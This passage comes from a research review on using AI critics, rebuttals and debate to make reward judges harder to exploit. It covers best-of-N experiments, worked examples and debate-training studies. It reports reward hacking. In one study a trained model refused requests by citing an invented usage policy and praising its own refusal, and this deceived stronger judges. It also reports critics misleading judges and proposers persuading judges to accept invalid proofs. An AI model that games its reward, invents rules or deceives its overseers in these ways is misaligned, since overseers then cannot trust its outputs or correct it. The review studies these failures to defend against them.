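This formula gives 1.40 nats for *n* = 10 and 2.05 for *n* = 20. The latter is the highest proposer pressure that Arcadia Alignment plot in their sampling experiment. Because of the logarithm, even 60,000 samples give only about 10 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the exact divergence levels off below it.

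These figures do not convert into a number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same amount of optimization or over-optimization, and they advise against comparing methods by KL. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. Suppose the model covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the true reward under reinforcement learning increases by β*d* log *k*, so for a given number of stages the benefit grows in proportion to *d*. The value of updating the critic might likewise grow with pressure on the proposer. However, the new reward models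 learn from fresh human labels, while the critic learns from the verdicts of the same frozen judge. Updating the critic can therefore help only with errors that the judge will recognize once someone points them out.

How much optimization a reward can bear also depends on the information behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as

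$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further optimization has little left to gain and risks making the answers worse. In tests with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, the peak gain grew with *M* much as predicted. That growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%. A frozen AI judge has no directly comparable *M*. Still, it seems reasonable to expect that a critic who gives the judge new information lets the proposer optimize further before its accuracy falls.

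### Stronger judges have the same problem

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before giving a score are harder to exploit. They treated the scores of the open model gpt-oss-120b as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them on a scale from 0 to 9, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used those judges to train other models for up to 1,200 steps.

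Models learned to exploit every judge that scored without reasoning. Most of the models trained on these judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent the fall. A penalty on KL divergence did not prevent it either.

The reasoning judges appeared to do much better, because the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with their own. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy forbidding that specific request, and add a note praising the refusal. They found this strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. gpt-oss-120b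 still failed to detect the strategy after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target it.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted this. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b stopped giving high scores to models trained on the larger judge, while models trained on the smaller one learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. Testing a critic only on answers from an untrained proposer could similarly mispredict how it will perform in training. The study included no critics, so we don't know whether one would have exposed the invented policies.

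### The critic has to change the ranking

In best-of-*n* selection, only the order of the scores matters. If *n* = 1, the proposer draws one answer and keeps it whatever score the judge gives it. Proposer accuracy is then the share of right answers in the pool, and no critic can change it. This follows from the setup, so it isn't evidence that critics are useless.

There is little room for improvement at *n* = 2 either. Arcadia Alignment point out that a best-of-2 proposer can't be perfect even with a perfect reward. If half of the pool is right, both draws are wrong a quarter of the time, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

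A critic can also make the judge harsher without changing which answer scores highest. Suppose the judge gives three answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a more forceful critic lowers each by 0.3. The proposer's win rate drops, but the same answer still comes first.

The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. It turns the reward *r*ᵢ of attempt *i* into

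$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Subtracting 0.3 from every reward also lowers the mean by 0.3, so the result is unchanged. A falling win rate for the proposer therefore doesn't show that the critic has improved the training signal. If the critic goes so far that every attempt scores zero, the attempts can no longer be told apart and the proposer learns nothing from them.

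Training the critic helps when it lowers *s*(*a*) for wrong answers relative to right ones. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

### A worked example

In an invented pool of answers, 50% are right, 49% are plainly wrong and 1% are deceptive, meaning that they are wrong but the prompted critic misses the flaw. With this critic, the judge scores deceptive answers 0.9, right answers 0.8 and plainly wrong answers 0.2, and it accepts anything above 0.5. A trained critic finds the hidden flaw, which lowers the score of deceptive answers to 0.2 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

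With the prompted critic, best-of-*n* selects a right answer if the draws include no deceptive answer and at least one right one. The chance of drawing no deceptive answer is 0.99ⁿ. From this we subtract 0.49ⁿ, the chance that every draw is plainly wrong. With the trained critic, a single right answer among the draws is enough. Proposer accuracy is therefore

$$A_{\text{prompted}}(n)=0.99^n-0.49^n,\qquad A_{\text{trained}}(n)=1-0.5^n.$$

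The table also shows a version in which only 0.1% of the pool is deceptive and 49.9% is plainly wrong. The trained critic's results are the same in both versions. The last column gives judge accuracy on the selected answers when 1% of the pool is deceptive.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | Proposer accuracy, prompted critic, 1% deceptive | Proposer accuracy, prompted critic, 0.1% deceptive | Proposer accuracy, trained critic | Judge accuracy, prompted critic, 1% deceptive |
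|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 92.8% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 36.6% |

Drawing more answers helps at first under both critics, because the draws are less likely to all be plainly wrong. But each extra draw is another chance of finding a deceptive answer, which beats any number of right ones. With the prompted critic, accuracy peaks at *n* = 6 and then falls. At *n* = 100 the proposer gives a right answer only 37% of the time, which is worse than not optimizing.

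The judge is always right with the trained critic, but with the prompted critic it is wrong only when the selected answer is deceptive, which makes its accuracy 0.99ⁿ. At *n* = 100, training the critic therefore raises the judge's accuracy by 63 points. A test on unselected answers would show a gain of only 1 point, from 99% to 100%, which would make training seem hardly worthwhile.

At *n* = 10 the judge accepts 99.9% of the selected answers under either critic, though under one of them the proposer is wrong nearly a tenth of the time. Someone who had the win rates but not the true answers would think the two proposers were equally successful.

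The trained critic's advantage depends heavily on how rare deceptive answers are. When they make up 0.1% of the pool, the advantage is only 1 point at *n* = 10 but 9.5 points at *n* = 100. An experiment with a few dozen questions would almost certainly miss the 1-point advantage.

### Saturation, threshold and harm

We define three regimes by plotting proposer accuracy against pressure on the proposer, with one curve for a prompted critic and one for a trained critic.

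In the saturation regime, the two curves coincide at every level of pressure. The prompted critic already ranks the answers as well as a trained one would, so training uses compute without making the judge more accurate. An experiment can establish this only for the levels of pressure it tests. With 0.1% deceptive answers, a researcher who stopped at *n* = 10 would probably report saturation, and would be wrong about larger *n*.

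In the threshold regime, the two critics' curves coincide until the prompted critic's curve peaks, and the trained critic does better only after that. Arcadia Alignment suggest this pattern is possible, since the benefit of optimizing the critic may appear only once the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted debate. The worked example supports a weaker claim, because its trained critic is already 1 point ahead at *n* = 2 and nearly 6 points ahead at the peak.

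The gap between the two curves in the example equals the chance that the draws include at least one right answer and at least one deceptive one. That chance is zero for a single draw and positive for two or more. Accuracy still rises until *n* = 6 because selection removes plainly wrong answers faster than it lets in deceptive ones. The condition "only once the proposer over-optimizes" is therefore stricter than the mechanism requires, and a developer who waits for accuracy to fall before training the critic may lose some of the benefit.

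A sharper threshold is more plausible in reinforcement learning, where training can produce kinds of answers that the original model almost never gave. In the experiments with reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had discovered an effective strategy. If deceptive answers appear this late, a trained critic may have nothing extra to catch before then.

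In the harm regime, the trained-critic curve falls below the prompted one because the critic wins by misleading the judge. Unstable training could also lower the curve, so to establish that the critic is misleading the judge, we would also need to see the judge reject more right answers after reading the trained critic's objections. Critics have learned to mislead judges in practice. Kenton and colleagues, for example, had to limit critique length because the critic learned to win by writing more.

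The regimes can also follow one another. Suppose the trained critic in the example still catches every deceptive answer but also talks the judge into scoring half of the right answers at 0.2. Now 25% of the pool scores 0.8 and the other 75% scores 0.2, a third of which is right. If ties are broken at random, proposer accuracy is

$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.75^n.$$

With the trained critic, the result at *n* = 2 is 62.5%, well below the 74.0% with the prompted critic. The trained critic remains worse up to *n* = 7 but is better from *n* = 8, reaching 96.2% against 90.4% at *n* = 10. With enough draws, the proposer usually finds a right answer that the critic has not turned the judge against. On unselected answers, however, the trained critic reduces judge accuracy from 99% to 75%.

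Drawing more answers does not help when the critic makes every right answer rank below some of the wrong ones. The proposer then selects those wrong answers more reliably as the number of draws increases.

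## Optimizing proposer and critic by sampling: the best-of-N experiment

Telling saturation from a threshold requires varying the pressure on the proposer and critic separately. With training, every combination needs its own run. In Arcadia Alignment's 2026 post, Gould, Martin, Aristizabal, Marshall and Pfau used best-of-*N* selection instead. From a large pool of answers and critiques, they could calculate what any combination of pressures would have selected. Adding a prompted critic generally made the proposer more accurate, but selecting the harshest critiques gave almost no further improvement.

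The experiment was the first from a new group in London. Arcadia Impact's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes a team of eight that works closely with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

### From a pool of debates to an accuracy

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That makes 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals per question, at a cost of about $500 for calls to the debater model and about $3 for judging. The judge gave each exchange a score between 0 and 1, based on the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". Best-of-*n* selection needs a ranking, and a judge that voted five times would have left many answers tied at five votes out of five.

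Suppose a pool holds *N* answers with different scores, ranked from 1 for the lowest to *N* for the highest. If best-of-*n* returns each answer to the pool before the next draw, the chance that it keeps the answer with rank *r* is

$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*. The second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below *r*, because in that case the answer was never drawn. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves a more general version for answers that are not equally likely.

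The calculation starts with the last move and works backwards:

1. For each critique, the researchers rank the rebuttals by the judge's score and use the formula to favour those that help the proposer most. The weighted average becomes the critique's value.
2. For each answer, they rank the critiques in reverse, so that the formula favours those that hurt the proposer most. The weighted average becomes the answer's value.
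3. They rank the answers by value and apply the formula again, which gives the probability of selecting each answer.
4. They add up the probabilities of the right answers to get proposer accuracy.

In the version without rebuttals, the calculation starts at the second step. The sample sizes *n* for the proposer and *m* for the critic can differ, so the researchers can vary the pressure on each independently. When *m* = 1, which represents the prompted critic, all 50 critiques have the same weight and the answer's value is a plain average over them. The optimized critic usually has *m* = 10.

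Working backwards takes the opponent's replies into account, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did not do when they had a model pick its most persuasive argument.

### Four answers worked through

An invented example with four answers and four critiques of each shows how the calculation can reward a better critic. With *m* = 2, the formula weights the critiques 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from harshest to mildest.

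| Answer | Judge's scores after the four critiques | Value with prompted critic (*m* = 1) | Value with optimized critic (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A, right | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B, wrong | 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| C, right | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| D, wrong | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Answer B has a flaw that only one critique in four mentions. In the plain average, the other critiques mostly outweigh that one, so B scores slightly higher than A. The optimized critic gives it much more weight, and B drops below A. The order of the other two answers does not change.

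The next table gives the chance of selecting each rank and the resulting proposer accuracy.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | Rank 1 (lowest) | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 (highest) | Accuracy, prompted critic | Accuracy, optimized critic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 43.8% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.4% | 5.6% | 94.5% |

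With ten draws, accuracy depends almost entirely on which answer ranks highest, so swapping A and B changes it by 89 points. A swap changes accuracy less in real pools because they contain many right answers near the top, and a critic that demotes one deceptive answer has little effect if another takes its place.

### Models and questions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters in the main experiment, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, was the main judge. The researchers switched off Sonnet's reasoning to save money. They also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges.

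They used 28 questions from three sets. Ten came from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems graded by hidden tests. The rest came from ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of the grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, and miniF2F-Lean, in which the proposer has to prove a mathematical theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each proof.

The researchers wanted questions on which the proposer could improve, so they kept those that Sonnet answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% and at most 60%). They later repeated the analysis on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet answered correctly in some but not all of 50 attempts. Rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI-1 in this second set, but the general pattern was the same.

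### Results in the three domains

Optimizing against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate on LiveCodeBench but lowered its accuracy, the usual sign of over-optimization. On ARC-AGI-1, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The proposer and the number of samples were the same in both cases, so whether a weak judge is a useful or harmful reward can depend on the domain.

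| | LiveCodeBench | ARC-AGI-1 | miniF2F-Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize the proposer, no critic | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises about 20 points | Proposer exploits the judge |
| Add a prompted critic | Accuracy rises, win rate falls | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, win rate falls |
| Optimize the critic | Almost no further change | Almost no further change | Almost no further change |
| Add a prompted rebuttal | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy falls |
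| Optimize the rebuttal | Almost no further change | Almost no further change | Almost no further change |

The prompted critic repaired most of the damage on LiveCodeBench and Lean. It made the judge accept fewer answers overall, and the answers that still won were more often right. The critic therefore improved the ranking of answers as well as making the judge harsher.

Arcadia Alignment conclude that deeper debates are more robust to judge hacking. Their Lean results support this for adding a critique, but not for adding a rebuttal. The rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy, so it apparently helped the proposer persuade the judge to accept invalid proofs. The researchers do not explain why this happened only on Lean. One possible reason is their prompt, which told the proposer never to concede. If the critic said that a lemma did not exist in Lean's mathematical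 library, the proposer was told to state the lemma's name and explain why its use was valid. A judge that cannot look up the lemma or run the proof is unlikely to catch a confident falsehood. In code, by contrast, a rebuttal can trace the program on one small input, which the judge can follow.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made little difference, but they did not select the debaters' answers for winning. In the best-of-N experiment, the proposer kept whichever of many answers did best after the whole exchange. Selection can turn a small difference in how the judge scores right and wrong answers into a large difference in accuracy.

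### Longer answers and a judge that reasons

A critique adds text as well as criticism, and Sonnet was working without its usual reasoning, so the proposer might have gained just as much from more thinking. To test this, the researchers generated new answers with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Before any selection, these answers were more accurate in all three domains.

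Debate still did better than longer thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but it did worse on Lean, where finding a proof seems to depend more on a long chain of connected steps than on objections raised afterwards. In two of the three domains, optimizing the better answers from longer thinking against the judge alone still led to over-optimization, so longer thinking did not remove the problem that the critic addressed.

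Limiting the judge to a single-word answer was another possible weakness, since a realistic training run would let the judge reason first. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers let Qwen3.6-35B reason and sampled its verdict eight times per exchange. This made the proposer more accurate when there was no critic. With a critic or rebuttal, the results hardly changed, and optimizing the critic or the rebuttal still made no clear difference. The stronger model's arguments helped the judge more than the judge's own extra reasoning did.

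That test covered only one domain and one judge. It also measured each critique more coarsely than the main experiment did, because eight votes allow only nine different scores for an exchange.

### When a harsher critique helped

Results varied widely between questions around the average. On LiveCodeBench, optimizing the critic improved proposer accuracy on five of the ten questions and clearly reduced it on one. After reading the critiques, the researchers concluded that the effect depended on whether the critic could compute a counterexample. When this was just within Sonnet's ability, some critiques succeeded and others failed, so best-of-10 had useful critiques to select. When even the harshest critiques contained no working counterexample, selecting them added no new evidence.

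One of the five concerned a random walk on a tree with *N* arms, each *M* vertices long. A player starts at the centre, moves to a random neighbouring vertex at each step and paints every vertex it reaches. The program has to calculate the expected number of steps needed to paint the whole tree. Sonnet guessed the formula

$$NM(NM+N-1)$$

and checked it only against the sample in the problem, where *N* = 2, *M* = 2 and the answer is 20. In the contest's official solution, evima, in *Random Walk on Tree*, derives

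$$M^2\left(2N\left(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1N\right)-1\right).$$

With one arm, the correct formula and Sonnet's both give *M*², so a one-arm test can't expose the mistake. With two arms, the correct value is 5*M*², but Sonnet's formula gives 4*M*² + 2*M*. These agree only when *M* = 2, which is the length in the sample, so a critic has to try a different length. The simplest choice is *N* = 2, *M* = 1, where Sonnet's formula gives 6 instead of 5.

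Both published critiques tested this case. In the weaker one, the critic miscalculated the correct value as 6 and concluded that the formula had matched by accident. In the stronger one, the critic gave the correct value as 4 and called the formula wrong, which reduced the proposer's score to zero. The researchers describe the stronger critique as successfully computing a counterexample.

The correct value is actually 5. The first step paints one end of the tree, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end takes three more steps on average. So the stronger critique found an input on which the program fails, but it was wrong about what the program should have returned. Its arithmetic mistake happened to be harmless because the program's output, 6, differs from both 4 and 5.

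The judge reached the right verdict without needing to notice the mistake. Had the program correctly returned 5, the same critique could have led the judge to reject it. Best-of-*m* selects critiques for their effect on the judge's score, and a wrong number stated confidently may have the same effect as a correct one. Optimization was useful on this question because the proposer's answer was wrong on an input the critic could think of.

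### When it hurt

The question on which optimization hurt was about a production line with several processes. Each process can use two kinds of machine, with different prices and capacities, and the slowest process limits the whole line. The program has to find the greatest output possible within a given budget.

Sonnet's program tried different output levels and, for each process, searched for the cheapest combination of machines. It used ternary search, which compares the cost at two points and discards the options beyond the more expensive one. That works if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises, but here the cost goes up and down because the program has to round up to whole machines. en_translator's official solution to *Sensor Optimization Dilemma 2* gives a safe method. Some cheapest combination always contains only a limited number of one of the two machines, so the program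 can try all those numbers.

The harshest critique correctly identified the faulty assumption, but it worked through two numerical examples and concluded that the search succeeded in both. It then asserted, without demonstration, that an example with more steps could go wrong. The criticism was sound, but a judge could not easily tell it from similar claims about a correct program.

A demonstration was not far away. In its first example, the critic used machines that make 2 products for 3 yen and 3 products for 4 yen, with a target of 6 products. If the target is 12, buying 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the larger machines and filling the rest with the smaller ones costs

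$$18,\quad 19,\quad 17,\quad 18,\quad 16.$$

The search first compares 19 with 18 and drops the option of buying no larger machines. It then compares 17 with 18 and drops the last option, which is the cheapest, so it returns 17 instead of 16. With a single process and a budget of 16 yen, the program therefore rejects an output of 12 that the buyer could afford.

The critic also miscalculated its own example, giving the cost of buying one larger machine for the target of 6 as 7 yen when it is 10. A critic with time to reason, or one that could run the program, might have found the failure by doubling that target. The researchers write that even the best-of-10 critic could not find a counterexample, but this describes Sonnet without reasoning and doesn't rule out that training or better tools could have helped.

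Because the critic had no hidden reasoning, it also often started naming flaws before it had found one, withdrew several of them, and only then reached a real problem. The researchers suggest that by then the judge had become suspicious of everything the critic said. Hidden reasoning would let the critic discard its false starts before writing the critique.

### Averaging critiques and picking the harshest

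Extra critiques can help in two ways that the main experiment did not separate. Averaging the judge's score over many critiques makes the score depend less on whether any one critique happens to be good or bad. Picking the harshest critique gives the judge the most damaging argument. In a follow-up posted in the comments, Arcadia Alignment compared the two methods using the same number of samples. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique had a minimal effect except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

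An invented example shows why averaging can do better. Suppose the judge scores a right answer at 0.8 after 70% of the critiques and at 0.3 after the other 30%, while it scores a wrong answer at 0.8 after 30% and at 0.3 after 70%. The critiques are informative, but any one of them may mislead the judge.

| How the judge scores each answer | Chance that the right answer ranks higher |
|---|---:|
| After one random critique | 70% |
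| By the average over ten critiques | 97% |
| After the harshest of ten critiques | 51% |

These figures assume ties are broken at random. With ten critiques, the harshest almost always lowers the score to 0.3 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it gives the judge hardly any information. The average keeps the difference between right and wrong answers and removes most of the noise.

The earlier pool of four answers shows the opposite. Only one critique in four found the flaw in answer B, and the wrong answer had the higher average. Picking the harshest of ten critiques would have found that flaw 94% of the time, while no critique brought the right answer, A, below 0.6. Selection helps when decisive evidence is rare and the critic cannot produce equally damaging arguments against right answers, whereas averaging helps when most critiques move the judge towards the right answer.

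This may explain the exception on LiveCodeBench. A working counterexample is rare evidence of this kind, and a rebuttal lets the proposer answer a false counterexample. Selection would then be more likely to keep critiques that remain convincing after the proposer replies. The follow-up did not test this explanation.

In the main experiment, the prompted critic succeeded with 50 critiques per answer, and the judge's scores were averaged over them before an answer was chosen. A developer who used one critique per answer for best-of-*n* selection would have a noisier score and would probably gain less. Training a proposer against a prompted critic with reinforcement learning might recover part of the benefit of averaging without writing 50 critiques each time, because lucky and unlucky critiques tend to cancel out over many updates.

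The benefit of averaging surprised the researchers. Debate-like aggregation had an advantage of about 20 percentage points, whereas recent work had found that simple majority voting does as well as more elaborate ways of combining models' opinions. For example, *Debate or Vote* (2025) examines multi-agent debate, in which several models exchange answers, and attributes most of its benefit to a majority vote among the models' initial answers.

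However, a majority vote counts answers, whereas Arcadia Alignment averaged a judge's opinion of one answer after different criticisms of it. Sonnet was also right in at most half of its initial attempts at each of their main questions, which makes voting less promising if the wrong answers tend to agree.

### How much the null result can establish

In summarizing their main result, the researchers say that a prompted critic and a prompted rebuttal are "sufficient on most questions". But in their discussion of the critic, they say they can't tell whether optimizing it is useful, unnecessary or harmful, and the evidence supports this more cautious reading.

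On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, the effect of optimizing the critic was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it looked mildly positive once the proposer was under more optimization pressure, which is roughly what we would expect if optimizing the critic helps only above some threshold of that pressure. The researchers tested this gain with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. They resampled the questions, then each question's answers and each answer's critiques, and compared both critics on the same resamples. The 95% intervals were too wide to say whether the gain was more than chance.

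More samples from the same pool would not have solved this, because optimization concentrates the weight on fewer and fewer items. A common measure of how many items a weighted average effectively uses is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a pool of 50, the formula gives:

| Selection | Effective number of items | Weight of the top-ranked item |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best-of-1 | 50 | 2% |
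| Best-of-10 | About 9.5 | 18% |
| Best-of-20 | About 5 | 33% |

At the highest pressure on the proposer, one answer to each question therefore carries a third of that question's weight. With ten questions, whether one such answer is correct changes average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Optimizing the critic adds noise, because the value of each answer then depends mostly on a few of its critiques. This method is therefore least reliable at measuring the effect of a better critic under the conditions where that effect should be largest.

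Accuracy also had limited room to rise. In two of the three domains, the prompted critic and rebuttal brought the proposer close to saturation. Part of that limit comes from the answer pool. If one answer in eight is right, even a perfect reward gives best-of-10 an accuracy of only

$$1-(7/8)^{10}=74\%.$$

If the prompted critic already reaches that limit, a better critic can't improve the result. Harder questions would leave more room for improvement, as long as the pool still contained some right answers.

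Arcadia Alignment suspect that optimizing the critic may begin to help once the proposer exploits the prompted debate, but the proposer generally did not reach that stage. Some of their curves for the prompted critic had begun to bend downwards, which could be the start of over-optimization or just the growing noise. Because the experiment stopped at best-of-20, both saturation and a threshold remain possible.

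The researchers anticipated the objection that best-of-*N* is too weak to stand in for training, since it uses about as many samples as one step of reinforcement learning. They reply that a single training step changes a model only slightly, while selection shows directly where the reward is pushing it. In their experiment, the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points, and without a critic its accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell. This shows that the pressure on the proposer was enough to exploit a judge with no critique, but not that it was enough to exploit a judge that had read one.

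They also regard success under best-of-*N* as necessary, though not sufficient, for a debate protocol to work in training. Their null result would be strong evidence against training the critic if that were strictly true, but a critic might learn to build counterexamples that never appeared among its first 50 critiques, so training could succeed even if selection fails. Kenton and colleagues report that a frozen critic did no better than no critic in their preliminary training runs, which fits less well with the success of prompted critics here.

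Best-of-N selects critiques separately for each question, so it also cannot detect what the researchers call "universal judge-hacking", in which the critic uses the same trick against the judge on every question. A trick that works moderately well on every question might never stand out among 50 critiques, but could become the critic's main strategy after thousands of training updates.

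## Training both debaters: the reading-comprehension experiments

Researchers had already trained debaters in 2023 and 2024, but in a different setup. Two debaters each defended an assigned answer to a question about a story, and the judge had to choose between the answers without reading the story. The researchers measured how often the judge chose the correct answer.

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words. Experimenters keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Debaters may quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text. Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters an advantage even if the judge is equally capable. Debaters often lack this advantage when the judge can see everything they see.

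### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic, 2023

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes training Claude 2 to debate in a single turn, with each debater writing its speech without seeing the other's. Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. The judge was trained too, on the correct answers to the 1,586 training questions. The longer-term plan was to train a judge on questions with known answers, then freeze it and train the debaters on a new task.

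Training made the debaters more persuasive. Their Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses as in chess, rose during training and rose further with best-of-N selection. But on 500 held-out questions, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy.

Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over the run. Those figures compare successive versions of the judge, each averaged over the whole set of debaters, so they measure the benefit of training the judge. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any speeches, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had apparently learned to weigh arguments.

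In earlier runs with an untrained judge, debaters defending the wrong answer learned to open by granting that the right one looked correct "at first glance", which helped persuade the judge. Training the judge as well stopped this from being a problem.

### Optimized debaters, early 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debaters without changing their weights. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-N selection and a method in which a second model criticises a draft speech before the debater rewrites it. A model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive speeches without seeing the story.

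With GPT-4-Turbo debaters and best-of-16 selection, AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, AI judges reached 48% and human judges 60%. These gaps measure the value of hearing a debate at all, so they provide little evidence about optimization.

The evidence on optimization comes from Khan and colleagues, who rated debaters in a tournament and then had each debate a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Every model was more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with its overall rating. The choice of language model predicted the rating best, so much of the trend reflects differences between models, but it also appeared among the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo alone.

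In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This difference may be partly because the judge was too easily persuaded, as it sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

### Self-play training, late 2024

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested whether the trend would hold when the debaters were actually trained and the judge was harder to mislead. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts until its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the judge was probably more capable than they were, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story.

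The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. It then trained with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. It ignores how much better the first response is. Arnesen and colleagues used that information. If the judge ends up with average confidence *C*₀ in the debater's answer after one speech and *C*₁ after another, the model should learn to prefer the first speech with probability

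$$\sigma\big(7\,(C_0-C_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Confidences of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 80%, while 0.62 and 0.60 give 53%, so a very small difference in confidence hardly changes the model.

In a two-turn debate, the value of an opening speech depends on the speeches that follow it. The researchers therefore had one debater write two openings, then two follow-ups to each, producing four complete debates for the judge to score. An opening's value is the average score of the two debates that contain it. Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions.

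The model's estimated win rate against its other saved versions rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 held-out questions rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 questions (p < 10⁻⁶). The p-value was presumably calculated from debates by many saved versions of the model, since a difference of 17 verdicts alone would not make it that small.

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

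| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with replies | 77% |

Training made the consultants more persuasive too. The judge accepted their answer 36% of the time at the start of training and about half the time by the end. But the judge's accuracy did not improve significantly in any of the three consultancy formats, even double consultancy, where the judge hears two increasingly persuasive consultants and chooses between them.

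A one-turn version of the experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of training. With no replies, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, so they differ only in whether the speaker trained against an opponent. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. From halfway through, they were more accurate with every debate-trained version than with any consultancy-trained one, though the lead over the final consultancy version was not significant. Training against an opponent evidently taught the model something useful to the judge, but both speakers in each debate had received the same training.

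### Better criticism or better quotation

A judge who cannot read the story benefits from seeing more of it. By the end of training, the debaters in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment quoted 96% more words than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first. In the Anthropic experiment, where stronger debaters did not clearly help the judge, Radhakrishnan reports that the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant. This pattern fits the idea that judges became more accurate because debaters quoted more of the story, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

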